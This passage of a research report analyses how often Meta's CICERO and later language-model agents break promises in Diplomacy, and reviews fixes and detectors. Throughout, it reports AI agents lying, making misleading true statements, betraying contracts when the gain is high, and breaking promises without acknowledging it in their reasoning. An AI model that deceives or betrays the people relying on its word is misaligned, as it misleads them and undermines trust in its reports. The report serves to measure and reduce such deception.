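The program doesn't detect false promises of alliance. In one example, a person playing Italy told CICERO, which was playing Turkey, that they were open to working together against Austria. This was a lie, but the message named no move, so the program had nothing to compare with Italy's orders. CICERO also offered alliances that its intents couldn't represent, and the count of 53 would also miss any of those it betrayed.

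Long exchanges cause similar problems because the program looks back only one message for context. In one conversation, France and Germany discussed several moves and agreed to demilitarise their border, including the Ruhr, but Germany intended to move into the Ruhr that turn. Someone reading the whole conversation can work out what Germany promised, but the program couldn't.

The count also leaves out omissions and misleading truths, because in both cases the sender's orders match everything they promised. The program therefore couldn't detect the type of deception that CICERO's value filter encouraged.

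Later work on human lies suggests that a count of moves can miss many lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted the 842 lies that players had marked in Peskov and colleagues' 12 games. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. The rest included false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information. CICERO's false messages may have been a different mix, since it didn't choose its lies as people do, but nobody has sorted them this way.

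### One betrayal in 130 messages

Counting broken promises per message makes betrayal look rarer than it feels to the victim. CICERO sent about 130 messages per game in Meta's league. If one message per game had been a broken promise, its rate would have been 0.77%, almost exactly the rate in the 24 games.

A single broken promise can decide a game. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a case in which Italy told France that it would move its army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believed this and lost Burgundy, then Marseilles, to Germany. If France had recognised the lie, it could have defended Burgundy.

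CICERO's rate is also low partly because it wrote so much. Greetings and small talk add messages but no promises that it could break. An alternative is to count broken commitments per relationship, meaning one player's dealings with another over a whole game. Based on the number of players in each game, there were roughly 270 pairings of a person with a copy of CICERO. For each pairing, the program detected about 0.20 broken commitments by CICERO and about 0.23 by the person. Between two people, the figure was about 0.25 in each direction. By this measure CICERO still did better than people, but by much less than when measured per message.

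The most useful denominator would be the number of promises made. *Democratizing Diplomacy* counted this way for four general-purpose language models, using another language model to identify promises and judge whether the models kept them. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral.

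These figures aren't directly comparable with CICERO's because the models played against other programs and the judging method was different. CICERO's rate also depends on how many promises it made, which *More Victories, Less Cooperation* doesn't report. CICERO's 53 detections would amount to 35% of its promises if it had made only about 150 checkable promises to people, or one and a half per seat in an entire game. That seems far too few for a player that sent so many messages, so CICERO probably kept a larger share of its promises than these models did.

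Even a rate per promise would treat easy and difficult promises alike. Most promises in Diplomacy are easy to keep, because the player wanted to make the move anyway. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by first identifying every situation in which a player would gain by breaking a promise. They tested nine language models in six simple games where each model received a public promise to keep or break. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of all situations, but in games with two possible actions, they broke it in more than 70% of the situations where they would gain by doing so.

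This approach would suit CICERO because its planner chose a betrayal whenever the gain in expected score was large enough. Such an agent could keep nearly all its promises in quiet positions but break most of them when betrayal gained it a lot. Its overall rate of broken promises would look low, even though an ally couldn't rely on it when the stakes were high.

DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes "Deviator" agents that deliberately exploited this weakness by agreeing to contracts and then breaking them. This let them outperform agents that negotiated honestly. The simpler kind ignored the contract when choosing its moves, while a more sophisticated kind chose moves to take advantage of the situation. The harm to honest agents depended on which contracts the others broke as well as how many.

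### Did the honesty mechanisms cause the low rate?

The 24 games compare CICERO with people, who differ from it in many ways besides lacking its intents and filters. CICERO might have broken fewer commitments per message than they did even without those mechanisms.

CICERO rarely changed its moves at another player's suggestion. The researchers recorded each player's planned orders before negotiation began, and counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of attempts to persuade other people, but only 8.6% of attempts to persuade CICERO. A player whose plans are harder to change may have fewer occasions to break a promise, which could lower its rate of broken commitments with or without a correspondence filter.

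Bakhtin and colleagues tested what the mechanisms contributed by switching them off in the simulated games against six copies of the imitation program. Each version of CICERO played 280 games, 40 as each country.

| Version of CICERO | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% ± 1.7 |
| Without intents, and with all filtering off | 35.5% ± 1.8 |
| Without the nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8 |
| Without dialogue | 13.7% ± 1.2 |
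| Standard, but sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% ± 1.9 |

Removing the mechanisms appears to have raised the score slightly, but the margins of error are so large that the difference could be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the extra messages CICERO sent without filters. Scores rose a lot when it sent four times as many messages, which supports this explanation.

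The version without intents or filtering scored 14.5% against six copies of CICERO, almost exactly an equal share. These opponents were less easily won over by extra messages.

These simulations don't show how the mechanisms affected honesty, because Meta reported only the scores, and an agent could gain points while breaking either more promises or fewer. The tests also don't separate the effects of the mechanisms that matter most here. One version had neither intents nor filters, and another lacked only the nonsense filters. Meta didn't report results for a version that lacked only the correspondence filter or only the value filter.

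*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports 180 games between copies of CICERO. Three of the seven players wrote normally in some games, sent only messages about moves in others, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The type of message made little difference to how many supply centres they won. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, while the best type of message added 0.2 over random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report broken commitments for each type of message, and the copies that wrote normally always used CICERO's intents and filters.

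Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often CICERO keeps its promises with and without its honesty mechanisms. The closest evidence is from Meta's expert ratings, in which adding intents more than halved the number of messages that conflicted with CICERO's plan. This is good evidence that intents prevent some false statements. But the experts compared each message with CICERO's plan at the time, not with the orders it finally played, so the ratings can't show whether intents affected how often CICERO broke its promises.

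## Ways to make a negotiating agent keep its word

Nobody appears to have rebuilt CICERO to keep more of its promises and then measured the result. Researchers have tested several related ideas in other systems, but other fixes are only design proposals.

| Gap in CICERO | Possible repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False statements that pass the correspondence filter | Measure relative changes and check each unit | Design proposal |
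| Promises dropped after replanning | Raise λ, charge for broken promises, or send a correction | Design proposals, though tests with artificial agents support penalties |
| Promises for later turns | Keep a record across turns | Tests in workplace chat |
| Incompatible arrangements with two players | Share one record between conversations | Design proposal |
| Misleading truths | Remove the value filter, or train against creating false beliefs | Tests of the training in other dialogues |
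| Promises the recipient can't check | Warn the recipient about suspicious offers | Tests on recorded Diplomacy games |

### A stricter check before sending

The correspondence filter can't reject a lie if CICERO's planned action already had a probability below 0.5%. A relative threshold would fix that. For example, a filter that rejected any draft that cut the probability by more than a fifth would catch the earlier false promise to stay in Brest, which lowered the probability of the attack from 0.4% to 0.1%. It would accept "I haven't really decided", which lowered the probability of an agreed move from 60% to 57%.

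Checking each unit separately would catch some partial truths. When CICERO mentioned only its army's move to Burgundy, its complete action became more likely, but the probability of the fleet entering the Channel fell by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, so a check on the fleet alone would reject the draft.

The main drawback would be more false alarms, because small probabilities are hard to estimate and the filter already discarded many acceptable messages. Meta could measure the false alarms on the 1,013 messages it has already annotated.

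### Raising the weight on consistency

The simplest repair for dropped promises is to raise λ, the weight CICERO gives to playing as a person would after the same conversation. When the promised action is 30 times as likely as the betrayal, Meta's value of 0.003 protects the promise against a gain of about 0.010 in expected score. Protecting it against a gain of 0.05 would take:

$$\lambda = \frac{0.05}{\ln 30} \approx 0.015$$

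This is five times Meta's value. It would also have changed the outcome in the earlier example, where Germany's late offer turned the French fleet against England. Entering the Channel gained France 0.022, and the penalty would have risen from about 0.005 to 0.024, just enough to make France keep its promise.

But that penalty depends on the anchor policy, which, after Germany's offer, rated the promised move five times as likely as the attack. If the ratio had been only four to one, the penalty would have been 0.021 and the fleet would still have attacked. England's protection would therefore depend on a private conversation between France and Germany.

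Raising λ rewards CICERO more for playing like a human, whether or not that means keeping a promise. When people usually break their word, a larger λ would make CICERO more likely to break its own.

Raising λ to 0.015 would also make CICERO easier to exploit. When Russia falsely thanks CICERO for a convoy to Belgium, CICERO still goes to Norway if that move's expected score is higher by more than 0.0085. With λ at 0.015, the difference would have to be more than 0.042, about 30% of an average player's expected score.

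### Keeping a record of promises

A record of its promises would let CICERO distinguish them from moves that merely look likely. Each entry would list the recipient, the promised orders, the turn they are due, any conditions, and whether the promise is still open.

A program would read each outgoing message and add any promise in it to a list. The planner would receive all open promises whenever it replanned. At the end of each turn, the program would compare the orders with the promises due that turn and keep the rest on the list. A promise from 1902 that wasn't yet due would still be on the list in 1905, even if the anchor policy could no longer take in the original message.

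The machines handling different conversations would need to share the record. CICERO could then check a promise to England against its arrangements with Germany before sending it. If Russia falsely thanked CICERO for an agreement, the record would not include that agreement unless CICERO confirmed it.

*Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on agents that promise things they can't deliver, describes two older ideas of commitment in agent theory: an agent sticking to its own intentions, and a relation between agents that begins, changes and ends. CICERO's intents provide neither, because the planner can replace them after every message. Keeping a record of CICERO's promises would provide the second kind of commitment.

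Extracting promises from ordinary English is the difficult part. Meta's intent model predicts orders for every unit, so its output doesn't show which of those orders were promised in a message. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, only about half of the broken commitments that the program detected were real. If a record of CICERO's promises contained similar mistakes, CICERO would be held to promises it had never made.

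Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested records with language models acting as office assistants. They scripted 1,440 conversations in which the assistant promises someone it will do a task once a condition is met, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. In most, someone later tries to cancel the task.

Some models acknowledged a cancellation and then did the task anyway. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did this in 69% of runs where the person it had made the promise to cancelled directly. Having the assistant keep its own record stopped this kind of mistake in four of the five models tested that way. When given instructions about who may cancel a promise, gpt-6-luna behaved fully correctly in 49% of runs, and adding the record raised this to 83%.

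Those instructions address a different mistake. Without the instructions, two larger models dropped the promise in 83% and 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority over the promise cancelled it directly. A Diplomacy agent would need a similar rule. Only England can release France from a promise to England, so if Germany tells France that England no longer minds, France should ask England.

The results show that a record can help an agent keep track of what it has promised. But the office assistants had nothing to gain by breaking their promises, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would keep its word when it could benefit from breaking it.

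### Charging for a broken promise

To resist temptation, CICERO would also need a reason to keep the promises on its list. The planner could subtract a charge for each promise that an action breaks:

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a) - \sum_k c_k B_k(a)$$

The first two terms are CICERO's existing formula. *B*ₖ(*a*) is 1 if action *a* breaks promise *k* and 0 otherwise, and *c*ₖ is the penalty for breaking that promise.

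In the example with Germany's offer, the attack's total was 0.1831 and the promised move's was 0.1659. A penalty of 0.02 for breaking the promise would lower the attack's total to 0.1631, so CICERO would keep its word. The penalty would be the same whatever CICERO's other units did and however often people break promises in similar positions.

The penalty for breaking a promise is hard to set. In an earlier example, taking one centre from a rival late in the game gained 0.069, so a penalty of 0.02 would rarely prevent that. A very large penalty would make promises almost binding, but other players could then get a promise from CICERO early and exploit it. The record of promises would at least need to cancel CICERO's side of an agreement when the other player broke theirs.

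*Get It in Writing* (2022) is a precedent from research on agents that learn by trial and error. It let agents propose contracts that transfer reward between them, and any agent could veto a contract. In one example, an agent that defects transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other. The contracts helped selfish agents cooperate where each would otherwise gain by acting against the common interest.

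Diplomacy players can't transfer points, so CICERO's penalty for breaking its word would exist only in its calculations. The penalty might deter CICERO from attacking England, but England would get no compensation if CICERO attacked anyway.

### Sending a correction

An agent can also treat its partners more fairly by telling them when its plan changes. Each time CICERO replanned, it would compare its new action with its outstanding promises. If they conflicted, it would send the affected player a message based on the new intent. These messages would have to bypass the message scheduler, which doesn't receive intents, and the value filter, which tends to remove warnings.

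A correction gives up the advantage of surprise. In the earlier example with eight drafts to England, CICERO's expected score was 0.196 after a false reassurance and 0.164 after a clear warning. The planner could account for this by predicting England's moves as if England had already read the correction. An attack that works only against an unprepared England would then have a lower expected score, and CICERO might keep its promise.

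A correction also takes time to write, and England would need time to read it and change its orders. One solution is to forbid CICERO, during the last minute of a turn, from adopting a plan that breaks a promise. But then it couldn't respond to a late threat if doing so meant breaking a promise.

The office experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that agents need explicit instructions to notify people of cancellations. Sometimes the person who had received the promise let a colleague decide, and the colleague cancelled. The models told that person about the cancellation in at most 19% of runs without instructions to do so, and in 16% to 88% of runs with them, depending on the model.

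Corrections wouldn't stop the agent from misleading players with true statements, because those break no promise. Meta could remove the value filter, probably with little loss, since experts only slightly preferred the messages it kept. It could also change the training. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* reports that deception fell substantially when training penalized false beliefs in the listener.

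That measure would need adjusting for Diplomacy, because if it penalised every false belief England held, CICERO would have to reveal all its attacks. Penalising only messages that made England's beliefs less accurate would let CICERO keep a secret without misleading England further.

### Agreements that other players enforce

Players can also deter broken promises by punishing them. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in a simplified form of Diplomacy. They started with agents that played without conversation and gave them two ways to make formal contracts for the coming turn.

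In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is peace, and it takes effect if both agents propose it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. In the Propose-Choose protocol, an agent can offer each of the other players a contract that specifies every order for the two of them. Each agent then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect if both parties choose it.

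The agents simulate the next turn to estimate how much a contract would help each side. In Propose-Choose, they multiply the two sides' gains over having no deal and look for contracts with a high product, so a contract that benefits only one side scores poorly.

DeepMind first made the contracts binding, then let some agents break them.

| Agent | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every contract | Won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate |
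| Simple Deviator | Makes contracts, then ignores them | Won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks a contract whenever it expects to gain | Won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Stops negotiating with anyone who breaks a contract | Reduced or reversed the deviators' advantage |
| Sanctioning Agent | Works against anyone who breaks a contract with it | Won more often than Conditional Deviators when most players were Sanctioning Agents |

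The Conditional Deviator resembles CICERO's planner. It assumes that its partner will keep the agreement and looks for the action that would then benefit it most. CICERO differs mainly by adding a small penalty for unusual moves.

After player *j* breaks a contract with a Sanctioning Agent *i*, the agent spends the rest of the game maximising:

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

*V* is a player's estimated chance of winning. DeepMind set *α* to 1, so reducing the deviator's chance by one percentage point was worth as much as raising the agent's own by one point.

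DeepMind then built a Learned Deviator to find the best time to betray Sanctioning Agents. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is above one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate is below another. The team tried many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each. Under Mutual Proposal, the best version won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents and kept 99.8% of its contracts. Under Propose-Choose, it won only 1.0% more often and kept 99.7%.

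These figures are strong evidence that punishment can make frequent betrayal unprofitable for artificial agents, but they don't show that a partner could rely on the Learned Deviator at critical moments. Under Mutual Proposal, it began breaking contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke contracts, although it chose favourable moments and might have won many of them anyway.

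Meta could use a similar search to set CICERO's penalty for broken promises, trying different penalties in simulated games and keeping the one with which CICERO won most often. Meta would need new simulated opponents that punish betrayal, because the imitation program in its simulations hardly responded to what messages said. Since the search would select for wins, the resulting penalty might still allow betrayals late in the game.

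A Sanctioning Agent lowers its own chances of winning in order to hurt an agent that breaks a deal, so it may do better by ceasing to punish. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to stable, but not fully. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Meta's league offered little chance of that because its players were anonymous.

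Formal contracts are also much easier to check than conversation, but they place a burden on the agents. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes this burden as having to specify acceptable contracts for every joint action in every situation. DeepMind reduced it by using a single peace contract or considering only a sample of possible deals. Neither method would help an agent work out what a person meant by "let's work together".

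### Warning the recipient

An outside check can help even if the sending agent's developers do nothing. *Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, introduces CTRL-D, a detector for offers that are too good to be true. It translates a proposal into orders, then uses CICERO's value function to compare what would happen if the players followed the proposal with what would happen if they did something else.

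The detector calculates three quantities. Player *i* is the recipient and player *j* is the sender. The 

proposed actions are *â*, and *a* stands for what each player might do instead.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bait} &= u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)\\
\text{Switch} &= u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)\\
\text{Edge} &= u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest. Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender then breaks the promise. Edge is what a sender who plans a betrayal gains if the recipient accepts.

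In an invented example, England offers to support a French attack on Belgium if France stops guarding Brest. France's expected score is 0.20 if both follow the proposal, 0.16 if France keeps guarding Brest while England helps, and 0.11 if France accepts and England takes Brest. The bait is what France gains by accepting if England keeps its word, 0.04. The switch is what France loses if England breaks its word, 0.09. England's planned attack is worth 0.21 to England if France leaves Brest open and 0.17 if France guards it, so the edge, which is what England gains when France leaves Brest open, is 0.04.

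A small neural network combines these values with a numerical representation of the message's wording. The researchers trained it on messages from Peskov and colleagues' games and tested it on 1,000 others from the same games, including 80 lies.

| Detector | Share of warnings that were correct | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected orders | 96.0% | 30.0% |
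| Language model judging the message directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Language model comparing proposed and predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. When the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged messages directly, it caught 44 lies but also flagged 412 truthful messages, so many that players would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

The team aimed to catch as many lies as possible, and CTRL-D did poorly by that standard. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal it could translate into orders. It would usually miss false friendship and invented excuses for the same reason.

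The researchers also ran CTRL-D on Meta's collection of about 40,000 games. It flagged 1.4% of the messages they sampled, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders judged 72.7% of the warnings correct. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers can't tell how many CTRL-D missed. They also haven't tested whether warnings help people during a game.

CTRL-D may work better on CICERO's messages than on people's, because it estimates the gain from betrayal with the same value function that guides CICERO's choice of move. This is untested, since the paper doesn't report separate results for CICERO's messages. CICERO could also run this calculation on its own draft messages and avoid promises it would have a strong incentive to break. It would then make fewer promises, and some of the ones it withheld could have helped both sides.

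### Promises by later language models

Newer language models can play full Diplomacy without CICERO's specialised training, but the available measurements don't suggest that they reliably keep their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, four models each played eight games as France and broke a third to a half of their promises overall. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to join an attack, compared with 19% to 49% of defensive promises such as non-aggression pacts.

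Some of these failures may reflect poor play. General-purpose models often wrote invalid support orders, so a model could have tried to keep a promise and failed. The language models that judged the promises may also have made mistakes. In a check on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

These models negotiate first and submit orders afterwards. The paper doesn't describe any step that bases each message on a fixed set of orders or rejects messages that contradict those orders. Neither these models nor the ones in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* appear to tie messages to plans as CICERO did.

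Experiments in simpler games suggest that such a link could still help. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three language models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to do so in private, and in the conditions with the most deception this was true more than 90% of the time. A filter that compared each announcement with the private plan could have caught many of these misleading announcements before the model sent them.

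Comparing an agent's promise directly with its chosen action would be more dependable than checking its reasoning for an admission that it is breaking the promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues had another model examine the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. When most of the models broke a promise, they usually didn't acknowledge it in their reasoning. A direct comparison would catch these cases too.
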